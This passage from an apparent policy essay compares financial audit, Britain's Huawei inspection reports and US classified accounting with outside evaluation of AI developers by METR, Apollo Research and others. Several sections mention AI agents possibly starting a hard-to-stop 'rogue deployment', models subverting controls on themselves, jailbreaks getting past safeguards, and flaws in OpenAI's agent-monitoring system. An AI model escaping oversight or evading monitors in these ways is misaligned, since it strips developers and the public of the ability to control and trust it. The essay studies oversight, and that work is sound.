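| Someone inspects the attester's work | Yes, for listed companies | No established inspector | Yes, with funding and legal powers |
| The attester is liable for careless work | Yes, within limits that vary by country | Unclear | Yes, by contract or statute |
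| Errors come to light later | Often | Sometimes for misuse, seldom for rare catastrophes | Only in part |

The hospital manager can't read Tarn's working papers or find out how often Tarn would object to a false claim. An inspector could partly solve this problem by reading the papers for twenty engagements and publishing how many fell short. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards and could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. The nonprofit's staff would need clearance to see very sensitive material, which would increase the number of people who might leak it. Inspecting a random sample of engagements on the evaluator's own premises would keep that risk fairly low.

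Investors and clients can sometimes sue a careless auditor, which gives audit firms a financial reason to object to faulty accounts. AI evaluators are small by comparison, and one large judgment could put most of them out of business. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. The compromise is sensible in principle, but AI evaluation has hardly any established best practice, so the protection would probably cover careless work too until somebody writes the standards.

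Safety claims also go out of date faster than accounts. An auditor gives an opinion on a year that is over, and nothing the company does in March changes what it had in the bank in December. But Calder can update its assistant the week after Tarn signs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For Calder, a new model or a change to the safeguards would end the attestation, and a newly published method of attack might too.

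Financial auditors get help from the arithmetic of bookkeeping, and this will be the hardest support to reproduce in AI attestation. The inventory at the end of one year is the inventory at the start of the next, so a company that overstates it by £5 million to raise this year's profit will see next year's profit fall by the same amount, unless it repeats the overstatement. A company that reports cash it doesn't have will also eventually fail to pay a debt. This can take a long time, as it did at the German payments company Wirecard, but large frauds tend to become harder to hide. A developer that makes a false claim about its safeguards doesn't have to make a larger one the following year, and nothing may go wrong until a capable attacker tries to get past them.

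Developers could create some of this pressure for themselves. Calder might publish a forecast with each model, such as how many hours an expert would need to get past its safeguards. In the next attestation, Calder would report how the forecast compared with attacks outsiders had found since, and Tarn would check the comparison. After five or six models, readers would have a record of whether Calder's forecasts had been too optimistic and, if so, whether Tarn had objected.

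## How do governments vouch for material they keep secret?

Governments often have to vouch for material the public will never read, such as records of how an intelligence agency spent its money or details of where a country's phone networks are weak. Officials with security clearance examine the material, and everyone else gets a short statement. An investor who distrusts an auditor can read the company's accounts, but the public can't check these statements in the same way. Government AI institutes now do something similar for AI models, and some of the older arrangements are much better examples for them to follow than others.

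### Findings from the institute, or from the developer

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models, often before release, under agreements with developers that keep many details confidential. Their staff see how a model behaves and sometimes how its safeguards work. The public may hear the results from the testers or only from the developer.

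In November 2024 the two institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The report gave an unfavourable finding about a named product and described the tests, but it came out four weeks after the model's release.

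In May 2024 the British institute also reported on five models, identified only by colours, and called all of them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. A legislator could learn from this that the industry had a problem, but a hospital manager choosing between Calder's assistant and a rival's could not learn which was safer.

OpenAI itself reported the British institute's findings in the system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with the model in August 2025. The institute's testers had seen non-public details of OpenAI's monitoring. According to OpenAI, they found several ways to get past the model's own refusals and one way to get past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was patching the last of these, and that anyone developing such an attack would in practice have triggered enough alerts to lose their account.

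OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But a reader can't tell whether the institute agreed with the reassurance about alarms, whether the patch worked, or whether the testers found anything else. Anthropic's account of its work with the two institutes has the same weakness. An institute could remove most of the doubt by confirming on its own website that the developer's passage is a fair and complete account of its findings. Such a fair-summary statement would give an attacker no new information.

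In one of its bluntest public verdicts, CAISI reported in September 2025 that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them and did not risk losing access by publishing the results. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which used the results to argue for American AI. This raises the question of whether CAISI could have published a favourable verdict as easily. Outsiders can partly check this verdict by downloading the same models and running similar tests.

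### Seven reports on Huawei

Britain's inspection of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, has a longer record. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the government vetted its staff as strictly as it vets intelligence officers. The staff examined Huawei's source code and equipment, then reported the flaws to Huawei, the affected phone companies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

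In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board to report each year on the centre's independence and competence. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The terms of reference, printed in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), kept information given to members confidential unless its owner agreed to release it, and gave GCHQ the final decision if members disagreed. The members, including Huawei's, agreed the 2018 report unanimously. They also decided that it needed no confidential annex, so ministers did not receive a franker assessment in secret, but the technical work behind the report stayed private.

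The Board was satisfied with the position in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* and in its 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*. Its wording became more negative in 2018 and again in the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, then changed less in the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* and the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

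| Year of report | The Board's conclusion on the risks from Huawei | Its view of Huawei's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | The centre had met its duty to provide assurance that the risks "have been sufficiently mitigated" | No overall verdict in the conclusion |
| 2018 | "Only limited assurance" that the risks have been sufficiently mitigated | A "disappointing" lack of progress |
| 2019 | "Only limited assurance" that the risks can be sufficiently mitigated in the long term | "No material progress", and no confidence that Huawei could fix the causes |
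| 2020 | The same | "Limited progress", and still no confidence |
| 2021 | The summary no longer gives a level of assurance | Sustained progress on individual faults, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

The Board used the phrase "limited assurance" in both 2018 and 2019, and most of the change was in what it added the second year. It said it had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan, a promise to spend $2 billion over five years, and pointed out that Huawei had made similarly strong commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement.

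### What the inspectors found

One reason for the downgrade in 2018 was that HCSEC could not be sure the software it had inspected was the software in Britain's networks. Its inspectors read the source code that programmers write, but the equipment runs a program that a build process produces from that code. To prove that the two matched, HCSEC had to rebuild the same program from the source code. In 2018 Huawei and HCSEC had managed this for one product, but a year later no British phone company had been able to use that version. By the 2020 report, HCSEC had confirmed a match for eight builds.

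AI institutes have a similar problem, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards after the test. An attestation should at least identify the version the institute tested, and the developer should have to say what it has changed since.

The NCSC also checked Huawei's own account of how it worked. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described its process for managing software components and showed some high-level evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC's team then picked the widely used encryption library OpenSSL and had specific queries about it run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities. Querying live data is a much better check on a developer's claims than asking a follow-up question, because Huawei had no time to tidy up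 the answer.

The Board published a surprising amount of this. In its 2019 report, it disclosed that one release of Huawei's mobile base-station software contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL. The next release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. The Board also reported that some code redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so programmers who followed the rules would still get the unsafe one. It thought developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". These details let other engineers judge how bad the problem was without revealing how to break into a particular network. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security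 by any national government to date.

The Board told the public in 2016 and 2017 that the risks were under control while serious faults remained. The NCSC's predecessor had first demanded proper control of Huawei's code and build tools in 2010. In 2016 HCSEC wrote a report on many of the remaining defects, but Huawei rejected its findings. The NCSC later concluded that the defects had been there all along and were present across the company's products. The body of the 2017 report was less favourable than its conclusion, since according to the 2018 report it had already described two of the problems and their effect on assurance.

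This is a good argument for repeated reports, because a Board that had reported only once, in 2016, would have left a lasting false impression. Suppose an inspector has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a serious defect in any one year. If the yearly inspections are independent, the chance of detecting it within four years is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Real inspections are less independent, because inspectors carry over their assumptions.

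### What "limited assurance" meant

Accountants use "limited assurance" for a conclusion based on less work. The Board used it to express low confidence, although HCSEC had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before. The NCSC said it could give even limited assurance only because HCSEC's work had made the defects in existing equipment fairly well understood. It expected the risks of new products to be harder to manage.

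The Board also used the phrase in two senses, one much narrower than the other. In the summary of the 2019 report, it applies to all risks to national security from Huawei's involvement in critical networks. Near the end, the Board explains that the phrase is "not a comment on the security of the UK's networks today" and concerns whether HCSEC can keep providing the information needed to manage the risks. Two people could therefore quote the Board accurately and give opposite impressions.

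The same document contains a favourable attestation. Ernst & Young audited the centre under ISAE 3000 and found no major concerns about its independence from Huawei's headquarters. This independence was important because a centre owned by Huawei could easily have become a public relations exercise. But the audit was close to a procedure statement. It did not cover the centre's technical skill or the quality of Huawei's products, so the result could have been clean even if the software was terrible.

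In Huawei's response to the 2019 report, its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report "attests" that Huawei's equipment has no backdoors. The NCSC had made the weaker claim that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found. It had also said it could not yet confirm that the code HCSEC read was the code in use, which would make a backdoor very hard to rule out. A developer can pass off even a damning attestation as an endorsement if readers don't check the original, which in this case was public.

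### What happened to Huawei

The downgrade did not lead directly to a ban. The Board had no power over what phone companies bought. In January 2020, after two reports giving only limited assurance, the government still allowed Huawei a capped role in 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July and announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G by the end of 2027. The Board wrote in its 2020 report that it had no input into that year's policy decisions.

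The UK government then sent legal notices to 35 network operators in October 2022. *Huawei legal notices issued* (UK government, 2022) attributes the ban to NCSC advice that American sanctions had made the security of Huawei's products impossible to manage. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from American chip technology. The minister concluded in the accompanying *Final Huawei Designation Notice* (2022) that the combined risks from Huawei significantly exceeded those from other suppliers.

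The inspections may still have mattered indirectly. Huawei had begun replacing American parts, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported early signs that the centre would need more effort to reach the same confidence in the redesigned products. That might have limited how many products it could examine, and so how many Britain could use. The government had tolerated poor software that its inspectors understood well, but changed course when the redesign was about to reduce that understanding.

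### American accounts that can be altered to keep a secret

The Board's unhappiness with Huawei was public, but the American rules for classified spending make a problem much harder to see. In October 2018, the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets accounting rules for US government agencies, issued the standard *Classified Activities*, or SFFAS 56. It lets an agency alter its published accounts where the normal presentation would reveal classified information.

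An agency may change how it presents amounts, as long as its net results and net position stay the same. It may also report a whole unit in another agency's accounts instead of its own, which can change both agencies' totals. The board can allow further changes through interpretations of the standard, which may themselves be classified. Suppose a department spends $300 million on a secret satellite. Under the first rule, it might be able to list the money under building maintenance, and a reader adding up the accounts would find nothing wrong.

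An auditor with security clearance could know about the satellite and give a clean opinion anyway. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fair under American government accounting principles, which now permit the change. The auditor may still have checked that the $300 million exists in the books, that the total is right and that the agency altered only what the rules allow. But the opinion no longer assures readers that money listed as maintenance was spent on maintenance.

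Critics such as Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that this goes beyond withholding information and lets agencies publish misleading figures. The standard-setter answered that it had to balance public access to financial reports against the need to protect classified activities. That is a serious point, since a visible gap in the accounts can help a foreign analyst guess what is missing. But it is a better justification for keeping the satellite secret than for publishing a false maintenance figure.

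Every agency that follows these standards must also disclose that accounting rules allow such modifications. Agencies print the same warning whether or not they have secrets, so readers can't use it to tell whose accounts have been modified. The auditor's phrase "no key audit matters to communicate" can hide a secret in much the same way.

AI developers should not get a similar rule. If Calder could change "six partial answers" to "none" on security grounds, and Tarn could then certify that the summary followed the rules, readers would be worse off than if the number had been visibly redacted. A developer may sometimes need to replace a precise number with a range, but the range should contain the true number, and readers should know that it is a range.

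### Britain's intelligence accounts

Britain publishes very little about the spending of its three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which share a budget called the Single Intelligence Account. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office and audits government departments for Parliament, examines the agencies' full accounts. As with other departments, the audit checks whether the accounts are true and fair and whether the money was spent on purposes Parliament had authorised.

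The public gets a short financial statement that combines the accounts of the UK's three intelligence agencies. The chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, by convention an opposition MP, can see the full accounts. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians with access to classified material, separately oversees what the agencies spend and do.

A taxpayer can learn from this roughly what the agencies cost together and whether the auditor objected. The auditor can qualify the opinion, as they can for any other department. But the combined total would not show whether one agency had overspent while another underspent, and a clean opinion would not mean that a surveillance programme was lawful or worth the money.

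For AI, the most useful part of this arrangement is the second reader. An opposition MP who sees the full accounts has a political reason to ask awkward questions and no reason to protect the auditor. Calder could give its sixty pages to someone in a similar position as well as to Tarn. An MP with no technical staff would probably miss a badly designed test, so the second reader of a red-team report would need scientific help.

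### What AI institutes could take from the Huawei reports

The Oversight Board's statements were informative partly because it had to report to the National Security Adviser on the same subjects every year, so a missing report would have been conspicuous. Huawei could argue that a detail was commercially sensitive, but the Board promised to take this into account only as far as it could still report properly on the risks. The NCSC also had the right to choose which products HCSEC examined. When a contractual matter limited that choice in practice, the Board complained in its 2021 report.

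AI institutes are often in a much weaker position because they test what developers agree to give them. A developer that expects a bad result can withhold its next model or offer it for only a few days, and the public may never find out. A missing statement is then hard to interpret, as it would be if an attester said nothing and nobody knew Calder had hired it.

A new law is one remedy, but Huawei's inspections also began as an arrangement between the company and the government. Huawei presumably accepted them because it wanted to sell to British phone companies. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to examine every relevant product at least every two years. Governments are also large customers for AI, and they could refuse to buy a model unless an institute had tested it and published its own statement. This would have less effect on a developer that sells mostly to private companies or abroad, and none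 on models used only internally.

Repetition is harder with AI because models change quickly. An institute can't inspect the same model every year for seven years, as HCSEC could with a line of base stations, but it could ask the same questions about each of a developer's models. For Calder, these might include how long experts needed to get past the safeguards and whether the last round of fixes still worked. The institute would have to name the models, because if it used colours, readers couldn't tell whether this year's Green was an improved version of last year's Blue.

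Institutes also have to grade a developer before they can downgrade it. The 2024 reports on Claude and on the five unnamed models gave test results but no overall level of assurance that the institutes could later lower. Even a crude scale would help if the institute explained what would move a developer up or down. The Board did this for Huawei in 2019, when it said that one good version of one product would not be enough and that it needed evidence of lasting improvement across several versions of several products.

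The Board could downgrade Huawei and still expect to inspect its equipment the following year. An AI institute that depends on a developer's goodwill can't be sure of keeping its access, so its staff may hesitate to write harsh criticism even if nobody has asked them to soften it. If an institute publicly downgraded a major developer and kept receiving its models, readers would have good reason to trust its favourable statements more.

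## Who controls what the attester sees and publishes?

Private evaluators depend on developers' goodwill at least as much as government institutes do. A contract usually determines what a private evaluator can see, how long it can look and what it can tell the public. METR and several others worked under such contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026. The terms changed a lot in that time, though not always in the evaluators' favour.

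A developer can influence an attestation at two points. Before the work starts, it can limit which documents, models and staff the evaluator has access to and which questions it can examine. Afterwards, it may be able to cut passages from the evaluator's text or block its publication. Limits on access can do as much damage as cuts and vetoes, even though they look less like censorship, because an evaluator can't report that information is missing if it never knew the information existed.

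### Anthropic's right to review, and then to veto

METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before METR published it in October 2025. METR thought this was reasonable because some of the material was sensitive. They informally understood that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not approve or reject METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review.

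That is a good result, but it doesn't show how strong the understanding was. Anthropic had little reason to test that understanding, because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. If METR had found the risk of sabotage unacceptable, the two sides would have had to settle a serious dispute without a written agreement on who had the final say over METR's findings.

The terms for METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026 were clearer and less favourable to METR. METR disclosed that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, although Anthropic's editorial control was mainly meant for removing sensitive information. METR could state whether Anthropic had made it redact anything. It said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions, with no general veto.

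Anthropic also let METR speak publicly about the review while it was under way. This limits the power of a veto, because readers can notice if the review never appears.

Anthropic didn't use the veto. Its check led to one change, when METR reworded a minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. In the published review, METR still objects that the changes in scale and training may have been large enough to make the older model's good behaviour a poor guide to the newer one's. Readers therefore get METR's judgement about the size of the change, but not the size itself. METR counted this as a redaction and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. A reworded sentence leaves no visible gap, so readers know about this one only because METR mentioned it in an appendix.

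OpenAI had a comparable power in June 2026, when it could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Four companies and a silent exit

By then METR had published one report that no developer could veto. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents in use in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

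Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its research was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy, not for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

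METR considered the lack of company approval a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could still protect itself by leaving the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any of its private information for the public report. METR acknowledged that any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

The option to withdraw was more valuable because METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures. A company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then decide whether to stay. Leaving would not have stopped the public report, but it would have kept the company's private information out of it. Readers also can't tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company started and left.

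Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this in the report only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. Several interesting details that supported METR's key claims were removed this way. None of these removals led METR to qualify its one-sentence assurance about redactions at the top of the report.

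The sentence may be accurate, but it gives readers less information than METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports did. There, Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR commented on the cuts under its four tests. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, a reader can't count the smaller cuts or see which company asked for them. Suppose Tarn wrote a report of this kind on Calder and three rivals. Tarn might leave out how many hours an expert needed to break one company's safeguards, because the number wouldn't change its conclusion about the industry. But a hospital choosing between the four companies might have wanted that number more than anything else in the report.

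METR also disclosed how its relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

The last of these choices is easy to defend one claim at a time, since most editors would cut a weak and marginal criticism. But if weak and marginal praise stays in, many such cuts would make the companies look somewhat better than the evidence warrants, even though no single cut would look wrong. METR stood by its conclusions despite these pressures, and because it disclosed the pressures, readers can at least allow for some leniency.

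A commenter under METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true in the spring of 2026, when a company could withdraw without anyone noticing. It became less true after the attack on Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI then needed an outside account that people would believe. METR wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

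### Sixty-one pages for OpenAI and a summary for everyone else

A developer can give an attester broad access but restrict what it publishes under the same contract. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

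OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the October summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

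OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use. The evaluators attributed this claim to OpenAI and said they had not verified the fixes, which kept the claim from looking like their own finding. Calder's patch is also untested, and Tarn could learn from their approach.

The terms were stricter in one respect than those of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which also involved OpenAI that summer. In that investigation, METR could at least publish a general statement about redactions. Readers can't reliably infer the terms of one engagement from those of another, even with the same developer, so attesters need to publish their terms with each report.

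### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, after difficult negotiations, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. A Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

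Six METR employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly explain the nature of the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the removed information.

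Few other evaluators get these rights. Anthropic is building three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the scheme. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, so Anthropic can still block publication of its review. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and this is the field where a mistake about misuse could do the most harm. Redaction would be enough to stop a careless review from helping someone make a weapon, so while extra caution may be justified, a right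 to block the whole review goes too far. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

The tiers also make "independent evaluator" harder for the public to interpret. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers should know that Anthropic had to approve it. They can still give the verdict some weight, but they should interpret the absence of a SecureBio review differently from the absence of a METR review.

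Even METR does not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to UA.News, Anthropic can also have all three removed from METR's publications. The first two will seldom matter much for a claim about safety, but architecture might. METR's assurance checklist includes the question of how much computation a model performs between visible words, which depends partly on the architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic is worried about leaks because METR's staff may also work with other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal sign-off, when the stakes really justify it.

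For the same reason, the embedded team has to keep its work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's first review of Anthropic began with a similar restriction, but the two sides later relaxed it so that the team could consult the rest of METR's core staff. Strict separation protects trade secrets, but it leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. The six evaluators share an office with the people they are assessing, so they could particularly use a sceptical colleague who works elsewhere.

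Cuts can be important even when they are limited to a narrow list of categories. METR's November report on the speed-up in Anthropic's research omitted some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions. The right to disclose such omissions is valuable, but here it only let readers know that findings were missing, and they still lacked the argument they needed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

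OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. At least part of the dispute concerned what employees may tell outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

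Balesni's account is similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a published letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

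OpenAI gave a different explanation in its statement of October 9, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it would continue to be extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI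 said the misconduct went further than that.

An outsider can't tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and OpenAI would be entitled to act if someone had deliberately ignored its confidentiality rules. But OpenAI is asking the public to trust an internal investigation whose evidence it withholds. A retired judge or similar third party could read the file and state whether it supports OpenAI's account, without publishing any personal details.

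The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who talks to an evaluator has to decide, often in the middle of a conversation, whether a detail is confidential. They might be fired for sharing too much, but probably won't be punished for sharing too little. If employees don't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong, the cautious ones will share less than they're allowed to.

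The Calder example gives a rough idea of how much this could weaken an attestation. Suppose Tarn can catch 60 per cent of false claims from documents alone, and conversations with staff reveal half of the rest, so that Tarn catches 80 per cent overall. If nervous employees make those conversations half as productive, the figure falls to 70 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a favourable statement then drops from 4.75 to about 3.2, and the hospital manager's probability that the claim is true should be 0.88 instead of 0.92. If staff stopped talking altogether, Tarn would catch only 60 per cent, and the manager's probability should be 0.85. These changes are fairly small for the reader of one statement, but Tarn would miss twice as many false claims, 40 per cent instead of 20.

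Tarn might not notice the difference. A refused document request leaves a record, but an employee who decides not to mention something leaves none.

The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said in its statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it signed with METR and other organisations. That fear did not come true, but the new contracts tightly limited conversations with employees.

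### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, 2026. According to the announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Assessors can also discuss the work with the researchers and engineers responsible for it.

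The four organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) run to date. It will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it has also preliminarily agreed to have METR test its monitoring. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps and possible improvements.

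Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. This may be very useful, but it is barely attestation, because the main readers of Goodfire's assessments work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to do this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other questions.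 Both will include the questions it could not assess.

The contract limits Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable.

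Similarly, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its own work "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

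A ban on removing unfavourable findings is hard to enforce, because much of what would embarrass a developer about its training is also commercially sensitive. OpenAI could often cite commercial sensitivity to justify a cut it wanted for another reason. Apollo's right to explain the effect of each cut is more useful protection, because Apollo can use it without proving why OpenAI asked for the cut.

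### What Apollo may do with a conversation

Apollo's terms are strictest about conversations with employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a private worry about a training run would probably not start a conversation on those terms.

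Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo calls this confirmation an "attestation", but an auditor would call it a written representation, because the developer is making a statement about itself. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

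Suppose Tarn worked at Calder on the same terms, and an engineer told Tarn that colleagues had tried rephrasing the twelfth expert's request after the patch. It had worked twice, the engineer said, and nobody had written this down. Tarn could rerun the test and, if the rephrased request worked, publish the result. If Calder had since changed the system, Tarn would have to ask Calder to confirm the engineer's account. If Calder refused, Tarn could report that Calder had declined to confirm a point about the patch, but presumably not that the patch had failed.

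The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be wrong or know about only part of a project, and an offhand remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. A developer would also be reluctant to let evaluators talk to its staff if any remark might be published.

But the developer shouldn't decide whether an awkward remark is reliable. A financial auditor would look for other evidence even if managers had signed. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI's signature is enough to make the information publishable, and if OpenAI refuses to sign, the information stays private unless Apollo finds other proof. A better rule would let the evaluator publish what several employees had independently said, as long as it labelled this as testimony and printed the developer's reply beside it.

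The value of the present rule depends on how specific Apollo can be about refusals. If Apollo can write that OpenAI declined to confirm whether monitoring covered a particular training run, readers will know what to ask about. They will learn very little from a statement that OpenAI declined some requests, especially since a refusal might have an innocent explanation.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

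In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. She said employees help an outside researcher find blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

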